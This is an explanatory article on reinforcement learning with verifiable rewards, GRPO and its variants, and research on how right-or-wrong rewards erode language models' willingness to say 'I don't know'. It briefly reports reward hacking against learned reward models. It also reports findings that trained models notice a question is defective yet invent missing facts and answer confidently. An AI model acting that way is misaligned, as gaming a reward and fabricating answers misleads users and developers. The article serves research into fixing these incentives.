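# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and its use to train language models to be honest and to abstain

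## How checkable answers become a training signal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains large language models on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes an answer, the program compares it with a known solution or runs a test on it, and the training algorithm raises the probability of outputs that pass and lowers the probability of those that fail. Developers apply RLVR mainly to mathematics, programming, and instructions with a checkable condition, such as a word limit. More recently, researchers have applied it to factual questions, hoping to train models to answer when they know the answer and otherwise say "I don't know".

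Training a model to be honest and to abstain requires a different reward, because a model rewarded only for right answers loses nothing by guessing. Most of the research on the subject concerns which rewards to use instead and what goes wrong when they are used in training. The training algorithm is nearly always the same one or a close variant, and the way it calculates updates from rewards determines what effect a given reward has in practice.

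### Policies, rollouts and verifiers

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the question and the text so far, and a sampler draws one of them. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is anything that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. Here the policy is the model itself, and the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. A *rollout* is one complete sampled output, including any reasoning before the final answer. Because the draws are random, asking the same question eight times may produce eight different rollouts, perhaps two of them right, and the training method depends on that variation.

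The *verifier* is a program that gives each rollout a number, called the *reward*. In the standard form, as described in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the reward is 1 if the output matches the reference answer, ignoring formatting differences, and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average reward over all the questions.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lists two checks besides matching an answer against a reference: running generated code against unit tests, and testing an output for a constraint such as a required format. He puts refusals to answer in the last group, since a simple program can reward those too. Where no reference answer exists, a second language model may judge the output, though the reward is then only loosely "verifiable."

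### Checked rewards and learned rewards

RLVR takes most of its methods from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare two outputs for the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers train a second neural network, the reward model, on many such comparisons, then train the policy to earn high scores from it. This works for qualities that have no answer key, such as helpfulness. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) credits the combination of a reward model and reinforcement learning with leading models to produce responses beyond those in the demonstrations they first learned from.

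The trouble is that a reward model is an estimate. It is most reliable on outputs like those in its own training data, and a policy under optimisation drifts away from them, towards outputs that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking. The company DeepSeek-AI cites it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) as the reason for using no neural reward models on reasoning tasks. It did keep them for general conversation, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, having found that more steps with a preference reward may lead to hacking. (The preferences behind its helpfulness model came from an earlier DeepSeek model, which judged each pair of responses four times with the order shuffled, so "human" feedback had already become a loose description.)

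*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an openly released family of models, compares using the verified reward alone with adding a reward model's scores to it. Adding the scores made results noisier overall and worse on grade-school mathematics. The report also shows that a verified reward does not guarantee good results. As the developers loosened the term that keeps the policy near its starting point, average scores across all evaluations mostly fell, even though the verifier had not changed.

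### From DeepSeekMath to 2026

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) before the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" was coined. The established algorithm at the time, Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), trains a second network alongside the policy. This network, the value model, is typically about as large as the policy and estimates how much reward to expect at each point in an output. GRPO has no value model and instead compares each rollout's reward with the average for several rollouts on the same question.

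Those first GRPO runs still took their reward from a learned reward model, so they were not RLVR. With 64 rollouts per question and about 144,000 questions, they raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 82.9% to 88.2%, and on the harder MATH set from 46.8% to 51.7%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes GRPO as needing no estimated reward model. That fits DeepSeek's later use of it on reasoning tasks, but the algorithm itself removes the value model, not the reward model.

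*Tulu 3* introduced the name RLVR in November 2024. It kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function that gave 10 points for a verifiably correct output and 0 for anything else. The roughly 30,000 prompts came from GSM8K, MATH, and a collection of instructions that each carried a checkable constraint. The algorithm was PPO. RLVR refers only to the source of the reward, so it doesn't require GRPO, an algorithm that can also be used with other kinds of reward. *Tulu 3* acknowledges that others had already trained models on answer checks to improve their mathematics. It claims as its contribution the extension to several kinds of task within a general-purpose training recipe.

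Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* combined the two and made the combination famous. DeepSeek-AI ran GRPO directly on a pretrained model, without first training it on demonstrations, and used rules to reward correct final answers and correct formatting. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, and training ran for 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. Average accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, produced output that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the company built DeepSeek-R1 with extra training stages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include these results, explains that rule-based rewards come first, while the reasoning skills are fragile, and preference rewards are added only after those skills have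 stabilized.

By 2026, published uses extend well beyond mathematics and code. Puri and colleagues train models on medical differential diagnosis. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, train them on general-knowledge questions, with and without retrieved documents. Both groups use GRPO. A good deal of the year's technical work keeps GRPO's basic design and focuses on which questions to sample and how much weight to give each.

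### Honesty, truthfulness and calibration

Honesty means saying what one believes, while truthfulness means saying what is true. A witness who sincerely misremembers the colour of a car is honest but not truthful, and one who makes up a colour that happens to be right is truthful but not honest. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct.

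Researchers have not settled what it means for a language model to believe something, and they tend to use something they can count instead. For example, Wei and colleagues sample 256 responses to each training question and treat the question as outside the model's knowledge if none is right.

A verifier sees only the model's output and the reference answer, not what the model believes. Suppose a model puts 90% probability on 1912 as the answer to a question, and one rollout in ten gives 1915. If the reference is 1915, that rollout receives the full reward, just as a well-founded answer would, and the nine that give the model's most probable answer receive nothing. RLVR therefore rewards truthfulness, to the extent that the reference is correct. It encourages honesty only indirectly, when the designer sets the rewards so that a model that doesn't know the answer gets the highest expected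 reward by saying so.

Wei and colleagues set a target for truthfulness that depends on the model's answers and not on its beliefs. Over a set of questions, truthfulness is the share answered correctly times w₁, plus the share of abstentions times w₂, minus the share answered wrongly times w₃. With the default weights of 1, 0 and 1, a model with 40% right, 25% abstentions and 35% wrong would score 0.05.

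Calibration is easier to check, because a program can compare stated confidence with outcomes. The Brier score is the squared difference between the confidence and the result, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A confidence of 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Puri and colleagues also report expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by stated confidence (they use ten) and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

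### GRPO, step by step

Take a single question, x. GRPO first freezes a copy of the current policy, π_old, and draws a group of G rollouts from it, y₁ to y_G. The verifier gives each a reward, r₁ to r_G. The algorithm then converts rewards into *advantages*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update makes a rollout more likely if it did better than its group (a positive advantage) and less likely if it did worse (a negative advantage). When the reward covers only the final outcome, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If a rollout has nine sound steps and a mistake in the tenth, the update therefore lowers the probability of all ten. Training distinguishes good steps from bad ones only by averaging over many rollouts.

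The quantity that the algorithm maximises, as given in *DeepSeekMath* with slightly different letters, is

J(θ) = E { (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ ( min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Aᵢ ) − β Dᵢₜ ) }

θ stands for the model's parameters, and E for the average over questions and over the random draw of groups. The first sum runs over the G rollouts, and the second over the |yᵢ| tokens of rollout i.

The *importance ratio* ρᵢₜ is the probability that the current policy gives to token t of rollout i, divided by the probability that π_old gave it. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so developers often make several updates from one batch of rollouts. The ratio equals 1 at the start. After the first update, the current policy no longer matches π_old, which produced the rollouts, and the ratio corrects for the mismatch.

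*Clipping* limits how much one batch can change the model. Suppose ε is 0.2, the value in *Tulu 3*, and π_old gave a token a probability of 0.50. If the token is in a rollout with a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.60 no longer increases the objective. If the advantage is negative, the same is true of lowering it below 0.40. Other papers use different settings. *DeepSeek-R1* reports an ε of 10 for the first training stage of R1, which sets the ceiling at eleven times the old probability and in effect removes the floor. It explains that a low value cuts off the learning signal for too many tokens, while a higher one can make training unstable. The *DeepSeekMath* runs made only one update per batch, so the ratio was always 1 and clipping had no effect.

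The *KL penalty*, β times D, charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this training. (KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) For each token, GRPO estimates it as

D = π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

where π is the probability under the current policy. The estimate is zero where the two policies agree and positive everywhere else: if the reference gives a token twice the current probability, D is 2 − 0.69 − 1, or 0.31. The coefficient β was 0.04 for *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so that it held the model back only from sudden moves.

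Many reasoning projects now turn off the KL penalty, which has become less common with the move to RLVR (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the penalty in RLHF keeps the policy in the region where the learned reward model is accurate. A rule-based verifier isn't learned, so this concern doesn't apply, and training without a reference model takes less memory and computation. This argument is sound for the reward, but it doesn't cover abilities that the verifier never tests. The fall in average scores in *Tulu 3* suggests that the penalty was protecting some of those abilities, which could easily include a pretrained model's existing readiness to admit ignorance.

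### Two right answers out of eight

Suppose that the policy produces eight rollouts for a question, two right and six wrong, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean reward is 0.25. The variance is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Each right rollout has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero: two large pushes up balance six small pushes down. (A program that computes the sample standard deviation, with 7 in place of 8 in the divisor, gets +1.62 and −0.54.)

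The size of a two-valued reward doesn't affect the advantages, which depend only on how many rollouts were right. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the same +1.73 and −0.58 whether a right answer is rewarded with 10, as in *Tulu 3*, or the rewards are +1 and −1. With three reward values, the proportions between them also matter, and normalisation interacts with the size of a penalty in ways that can't be seen from the reward values alone.

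If all eight rollouts are wrong, the mean is 0, every reward equals the mean, and every advantage is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing zero by zero. The advantages are also all 0 when all eight rollouts are right. In both cases, the question contributes nothing to the update apart from any KL penalty, even though the developer used compute to generate eight rollouts.

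If each rollout is right with probability q, a group of G rollouts is uniform (all right or all wrong) with probability q^G + (1−q)^G. At q = 0.25 and G = 8 that is about 10%. At q = 0.01 it is 92%, and even 64 rollouts leave a 53% chance that none succeeds. When the reward is sparse, meaning that the policy rarely earns it, most of the computation on hard questions therefore goes to uniform groups, from which the model learns nothing. Liu and colleagues state that reinforcement learning cannot improve a base model that cannot produce a correct rollout, because there is no signal to learn from. They therefore measured whether base models got at least one of eight attempts right before training, and found all the models they tested ready by this measure.

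### Variants

Three modifications of this scheme recur in work on abstention. Liu and colleagues proposed one of them, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), because they object to two of the divisions in the objective.

Dividing by length leads the policy to prefer long wrong answers and short right ones. The division spreads a wrong rollout's penalty over its tokens, so at an advantage of −0.58, each token of a 100-token wrong answer is penalised ten times as heavily as each token of a 1,000-token one. Liu and colleagues suggest that this artefact explains some of the steady growth in output length during R1-style training, which observers had read as a sign of deeper reasoning. They found the same division in several popular open-source implementations of PPO. Removing it stopped wrong answers from growing longer during training, while reasoning performance held up.

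The other is the division by the standard deviation, which Dr. GRPO also removes, leaving reward minus group mean. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains the objection with a group of eight answers split seven to one. It argues that the standard deviation of such a group is small, so dividing by it inflates the advantages and makes them larger than those in an evenly split group. This is true of the minority answer, since a single wrong answer among seven right ones has an advantage of −2.65, against −1 for each wrong answer in an even split. But the total for the group is smaller. Ignoring signs, the eight advantages add up to 5.3 in the lopsided group and 8 in the even one. Without the division, the totals are 1.75 and 4, so dividing raises the lopsided group's total from 44% to 66% of the even group's.

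The two versions maximise different quantities. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives that without the division, the expected update follows the gradient of q, so training raises the average success rate. With the division, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the update for large groups follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √q. The slope of that function is 1/√(q(1−q)), which is 2 at q = 0.5 and about 10 at q = 0.01. An extra percentage point of success therefore counts about five times as much on a question the model gets right 1% of the time as on one it gets right half the time. This extra weight could be a bias or a sensible priority, depending on what the developer wants from hard questions.

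RLOO, for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, compares each rollout with the average of the other rollouts in its group. *Back to Basics* (2024) brought it to language models from earlier work on estimation. Because the average does not depend on the rollout being scored, the gradient estimate stays unbiased. In the two-of-eight example, a right rollout gets 1 − 1/7 = +0.86 and a wrong one gets 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. These are the Dr. GRPO values multiplied by 8/7, so the two methods differ by a constant factor for any fixed group size.

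*DAPO* (2025) keeps GRPO's advantage formula but discards uniform groups, those whose rollouts are all correct or all incorrect. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes how the system samples more questions than it needs, discards the uniform groups, and continues until the batch is full. Hard questions require much more sampling. At q = 0.01 and G = 8, the system must sample about thirteen groups to keep one. DAPO also sets separate lower and upper clipping bounds, with a looser upper bound so that improbable tokens have room to rise. It divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead of by each rollout's own length.

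| Method | Right / wrong rollout, 2 of 8 right | Right / wrong rollout, 7 of 8 right | All 8 alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.38 / −2.65 | 0 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.75 / −0.25 | +0.13 / −0.88 | 0 |
| RLOO | +0.86 / −0.29 | +0.14 / −1.00 | 0 |
| DAPO | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.38 / −2.65 | group discarded |

Anyone who borrows DAPO's filter for abstention training should check whether the code counts correct answers or compares rewards. *DAPO* counts correct answers, so its condition would discard a group of four wrong answers and four abstentions, even when the reward function gives abstentions a higher reward than errors. *Learning from Hard Prompts* requires that the rewards in a group differ, which would keep the group in that case.

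### How far training raises the success rate

Mroueh analyzes where repeated rounds of GRPO lead when the reward is binary. In a large group, the mean reward approaches q, the probability that a rollout is right, and the standard deviation approaches √(q(1−q)). A right rollout therefore has an advantage of √((1−q)/q) and a wrong one has −√(q/(1−q)). At q = 0.25, these are +1.73 and −0.58. Each success thus affects the update more than each failure when successes are rare, and less when they are common.

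He then leaves out clipping and assumes that each round finds the best possible policy for its advantages and KL penalty. Write q₀ for the success rate of the starting model. His result is easiest to read in terms of odds, q/(1−q):

odds after a round = starting odds × exp( 1 / (β √(q(1−q))) )

where q is the success rate before the round. (A small constant under the root keeps it above zero.) The exponential is always greater than 1, so the odds after any round exceed the starting odds, and so does any value at which the process settles. With β = 1 and q₀ = 0.25, the first round takes the success rate to 77%, and later rounds bring it slowly to about 81%. A smaller β gives a higher limit. The process need not settle at all: Mroueh proves convergence only from points near the limit and under a condition on β, and one of his examples, with β = 5 and q₀ = 0.001, diverges.

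To test the theory, Mroueh trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K for one pass through the data, with 16 rollouts per question and β = 0.1. The average success rate on the 1,319 test questions, estimated from 50 samples each, rose from 21% to 37.5%. The theory correctly predicts an increase, but a much larger one. With β = 0.1, the multiplier in the formula is at least e²⁰, or nearly half a billion, so almost any question that the starting model ever got right should end near 100%. Mroueh attributes the gap to statistical and computational error. The formula also assumes that training can fully optimize the policy for each question separately, which one pass over a training set with a small model does not do.

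*DeepSeekMath* had earlier reported a result consistent with this. GRPO improved the model's accuracy under majority voting, where the most frequent of K sampled answers counts, but not the chance that at least one of the K answers was right. Training had made the model give correct answers more often on problems it could already sometimes solve.

If q₀ is zero, the starting odds are also zero, and multiplying them by any factor leaves them at zero. In Mroueh's experiment, success rates that started at zero hardly changed. On such a question, every definite answer the model samples is wrong, and the only truthful response it could give is that it does not know. A binary reward gives that response the same score as a fabrication.

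## What a right-or-wrong reward does to "I don't know"

Suppose a user asks a model for a stranger's birthday, and the model has no information about it. A random date is right about one time in 365, so under a binary reward, guessing earns about 1/365 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's answer is right with probability q, the expected reward is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q for answering and 0 for abstaining, so answering has the higher expected reward whenever q is above zero.

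GRPO trains this incentive into the model. In the earlier group of eight rollouts, two answers were right and six were wrong. If one of those six were "I don't know" instead, it would still get a reward of 0 and therefore an advantage of −0.58, the same as the five wrong answers. The update would then lower the probability of admitting ignorance as much as that of making up an answer.

In practice, training probably discourages the abstention more than the wrong answers. The advantages of the seven rollouts that attempt an answer add up to +0.58. When a model is guessing at a name or a date, its right and wrong guesses often begin with the same words, and the positive total makes those shared words more likely. The opening words of the abstention have an advantage of −0.58. Training therefore makes an attempt more likely, even though five of the seven attempts failed.

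The model learns nothing from a group of one abstention and seven wrong answers, because the rewards are all equal. A binary reward therefore neither discourages nor teaches abstention on questions the model never gets right. If the model stops abstaining on those questions too, the likely reason is that it uses the same parameters to answer all questions, so a habit of answering carries over from questions where guesses sometimes succeed.

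### The argument from grading

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* about the tests developers use to compare models. They argue that pretraining leads models to produce false statements, and that models keep producing them because of how the field grades them.

The pretraining part compares generating true statements with recognising them. Kalai and colleagues use the language model as a classifier that accepts any statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability. They test it on plausible statements, half of them valid and half random errors. They prove that the share of errors among the statements the model generates is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, less two correction terms that are often small. No classifier can do well on birthdays that are missing from the training text, because the other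 birthdays don't help to predict them. In a simplified setting of such arbitrary facts, the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training text is free of errors and contains many examples of "I don't know".

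One of the two corrections measures how far the model's probabilities for text differ from those of the training data. It is small after pretraining, which minimises this kind of difference, but later training can make it large. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and outputs "I don't know" to all others never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining, and they need a separate explanation for why it persists after later training.

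They attribute this to grading. They call a grader binary if it scores every response 1 or 0 and every abstention 0. If a test-taker knows that the grader is binary but is unsure which answers it accepts, abstaining never has the highest expected score, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. Every possible grader accepts at least one definite answer, and the number of plausible answers is finite, so the probabilities that the grader accepts each of them add up to at least 1. At least one answer therefore has a positive probability of scoring, while an abstention always scores 0.

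The proof assumes that the question has a right answer. On a question without one, a binary grader gives every response 0, so guessing scores the same as abstaining. This matters for the experiments below, most of which test models on unanswerable questions.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations from prominent leaderboards, including tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software repair. Nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model rate responses to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 5 or 6 to a fair response with some factual errors and 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user, so "I don't know" may still score below a partly false answer.

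Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) have since published a revised, peer-reviewed version of the argument in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It adds measurements on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the remaining 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first, despite its much higher error rate. With a prompt stating that only right answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini declined almost no questions and got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Its accuracy rose, but it made nearly ten new errors for each additional right answer.

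A further experiment tests whether judging models by accuracy would discourage developers from fixing the problem. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. With this change, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, while the scores imply that its wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%. A developer who selects models by accuracy would reject the change. It is plausible that developers do select models this way and that this explains why hallucinations persist, but the experiment doesn't test either claim.

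*OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, presented the preprint as a possible explanation of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues claim less, acknowledging that others had already noticed that binary grading fails to measure hallucination and tracing the usual remedy, a penalty for errors, to work from 1970. Their own proposal is to state the penalty in the question.

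RLVR creates the incentive to guess even without a leaderboard, because the standard verifier is a binary grader and the training algorithm directly optimises its score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, Vempala, one of its four authors, says post-training makes hallucination worse by penalising "I don't know" as much as an error. He also describes the work as entirely theoretical, so experiments are needed to show how much damage training does in practice.

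### Refusals before and after training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured that damage directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. "Reinforcement finetuning" is their name for RLVR, and the "tax" is the loss of a model's tendency to refuse unanswerable questions.

They built their unanswerable questions from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 competition mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote problems by deleting a necessary fact, making one ambiguous, adding an impossible condition, asking about something the problem never mentions, or removing the question itself. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver must find the erased number from the average of the rest. The rewrite omits that the integers start with 1, so many solutions fit. A model trained with ordinary RLVR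 assumed, with no basis, that there were eighteen integers, and answered 37. Two of the researchers checked 300 of o3-mini's rewrites and judged about 87% to be properly unanswerable. The test set of 246 problems contains only rewrites that people had verified.

Shi and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using PPO instead of GRPO. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. The reward was 1 for a right answer to an answerable problem or "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The baseline runs used only answerable problems, so "I don't know" always received a reward of 0.

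After RLVR, refusal rates fell for all four models on all three unanswerable test sets, in some cases by more than 80%. On UMWP, a set of math word problems that people had written or edited to be unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused only 30% of the questions before training and 8% after. A response counted as a refusal only if the answer box contained the exact phrase "I don't know", so "cannot be determined" would count as an answer.

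The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. The table shows results after training without and with this replacement. The first three columns are refusal rates on unanswerable questions, and the last is average accuracy over five sets of answerable mathematics problems.

| Model | UMWP (word problems) | SelfAware (factual questions) | Rewritten competition problems | Accuracy on answerable problems |
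|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 53% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 53% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 49% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 34% → 32% |

A share of 1% had little effect. The smallest model barely learned to refuse at a 10% share and needed 30%. At a 50% share, refusal rates rose above 90%, but accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

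Whether refusing or answering earns more reward depends partly on the share of unanswerable problems. Suppose a model can't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones, and solves an answerable one with probability q. If 10% of problems are unanswerable, "I don't know" earns 0.1 on average and an answer earns 0.9q, so refusing is better when q is below about 0.11. At 1%, refusing is better only when q is below about 0.01. At 50%, refusing is never worse than answering, whatever q is. Real models have some ability to distinguish the two kinds, so they don't behave this crudely, but the worse they are at telling them apart, the more the share of unanswerable problems determines how often they refuse.

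Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about their own uncertainty and the limits of their knowledge. They cite the rise in scores on SelfAware, whose questions aren't about mathematics (one asks where all aliens are located). Their evidence doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because their version of SelfAware contains only unanswerable questions and all their answerable tests are mathematical. A model that had learned to refuse every factual question would score 100% on SelfAware and lose nothing on the other tests. Training also gives no reward for "I don't know" on an answerable problem that is too hard for the model. The model learns to recognise a defective question, which isn't the same as recognising its own ignorance, and it still has an incentive to guess on sound questions.

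### Which stage of training does the harm

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) covered a much wider range of situations. They assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, questions whose answers are unknown or out of date, and questions that omit essential information, such as one that asks what dose to give a dog without stating its weight. For mathematics and science, they deleted everything before the final question in existing problems. A language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains.

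In the best-known result, two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, had abstention recall 24% lower on average than the ordinary models they came from. Recall fell even in mathematics and science, the focus of their training. When a question lacked necessary information, the models often invented it and answered on that basis. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of incomplete mathematics problems and worsened on another.

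These comparisons don't isolate the effect of RLVR, because both models learned to reason by imitating other models' written reasoning, with no reinforcement learning of their own. Their tendency to always answer may come from teacher models trained with RLVR, but it could also come from example solutions that always end in an answer.

*Tulu 3* allows a cleaner test because its developers released a copy of the model from each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that supervised training on demonstrations, followed by training on preferences, mostly raised abstention recall, while the RLVR stage lowered it. A larger version of the model gave consistent results. This is direct evidence against the binary reward, though it comes from a single training recipe that mixed mathematics with formatting instructions. RLVR also isn't the only cause. On questions missing essential context,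 abstention fell sharply during supervised training, before RLVR began. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations contained too few questions of this kind.

Other evidence suggests that reasoning models can often detect that a question is defective and answer it anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the models' reasoning than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that large reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. This is what one would expect if training had rewarded definite answers without removing the ability to notice a defective question. Kirichenko and colleagues hypothesize that reward misspecification is why longer reasoning makes abstention worse.

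### Confidence after RLVR

A model that never abstains could still warn the user by stating low confidence, but a binary reward doesn't reward accurate confidence either. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, through GRPO training on the DeepScaleR problems. The model's average confidence rose, including on wrong answers. On AIME 2024, with eight samples per question, a measure of calibration error that the paper calls PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362. That increase is modest relative to the starting value, and the model was already badly calibrated before RLVR. The test is also small, since AIME has only 30 problems a year. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes RLVR-trained models in general as systematically overconfident.

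Preference training can do similar harm. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the pretrained model was well calibrated and the model after reinforcement learning was not. GPT-4 dates from 2023, when reinforcement learning for chat models mostly meant RLHF, so preference training seems to have damaged its calibration. In *Tulu 3*, preference training raised abstention. These findings are compatible because a model can decline more unanswerable questions and still be too sure of the answers it gives.

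### Where reinforcement learning left abstention intact

Reasoning models don't all behave alike. Kirichenko and colleagues got mixed results when they varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1, which did better than the non-reasoning GPT-4o on some questions with false premises, though not overall. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's own summary of the preprint, states that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning. GPT-5-mini's many abstentions on SimpleQA are consistent with that. These results show that a model trained to reason can keep the ability to decline, but they don't show that a binary reward is harmless, since OpenAI may well have used other rewards.

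*Abstain-R1* (2026) is the more informative case because its reward is known. It includes unanswerable questions in reinforcement learning and rewards the model both for abstaining and for correctly explaining what is missing. During training, the abstention rate on unanswerable questions, the quality of the explanations and the accuracy on answerable questions all rose, with accuracy rising least. Responses also became shorter. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can therefore teach abstention as readily as it can remove it, if the verifier can detect when abstaining is the right response.

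## Building the verifier and the question set

Unlike ordinary RLVR, rewarding abstention requires a verifier that can tell "I don't know" from a wrong answer, and training questions on which "I don't know" is the right response. Errors in either change what the model learns, whatever rewards the developer chooses.

### Checking an answer

The verifier first has to find the answer in a rollout that may contain pages of reasoning. Developers usually tell the model to put its final answer in a marked place, such as a box or a pair of tags, and the verifier reads only that. It checks whether this text is an abstention and, if not, compares it with the reference answer. Some rollouts have no readable answer, and these form a fourth class besides correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues,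 2025) gave them a reward of −0.2, compared with 0 for a wrong answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 1 for an exact match.

The simplest check compares strings, but it rejects any correct answer written differently from the reference. *Abstain-R1* first used this method, which rejected 1/2 where the reference was 0.5, according to an early project page. It then switched to Math-Verify, a library that tests whether two expressions are mathematically equal.

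Such symbolic checkers almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject many right ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three of them on a strong model's answers to problems from four mathematics training sets. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but the checkers accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and 78% on one of the harder sets. A checker may not recognise that 3 hours equals 180 minutes, or that 0.5π can mean 90°. *TinyV* (2025) identifies ordinary words in the model's answer or the reference answer as the main cause of such rejections. Huang and colleagues also found that checkers reject more right answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to compare.

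A judging model, a second language model that compares the answer with the reference, handles paraphrase better than a rule-based checker, but it can both reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that, on 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none, while a judging model wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. In one case, the judging model accepted a response with empty answer boxes when the correct answer was −50.

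Huang and colleagues combined the two methods by sending the judging model only the answers that the rules rejected. The combination accepted about three percentage points more of the correct answers, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were still correct. Training with it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score to 57.3, compared with 55.0 for rules alone. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that a strong judging model matters most when answers are hard to compare and makes little difference for plain numbers.

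Multiple choice avoids the comparison problem, because the program only has to match a letter. But a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a correct letter is weak evidence that the model knows the answer. Some multiple-choice tests also list "I don't know" as an option, which makes abstaining just another answer to select. *Abstain-R1* removed that option from Abstain-QA, one of its test sets, for this reason.

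### Factual questions and partial answers

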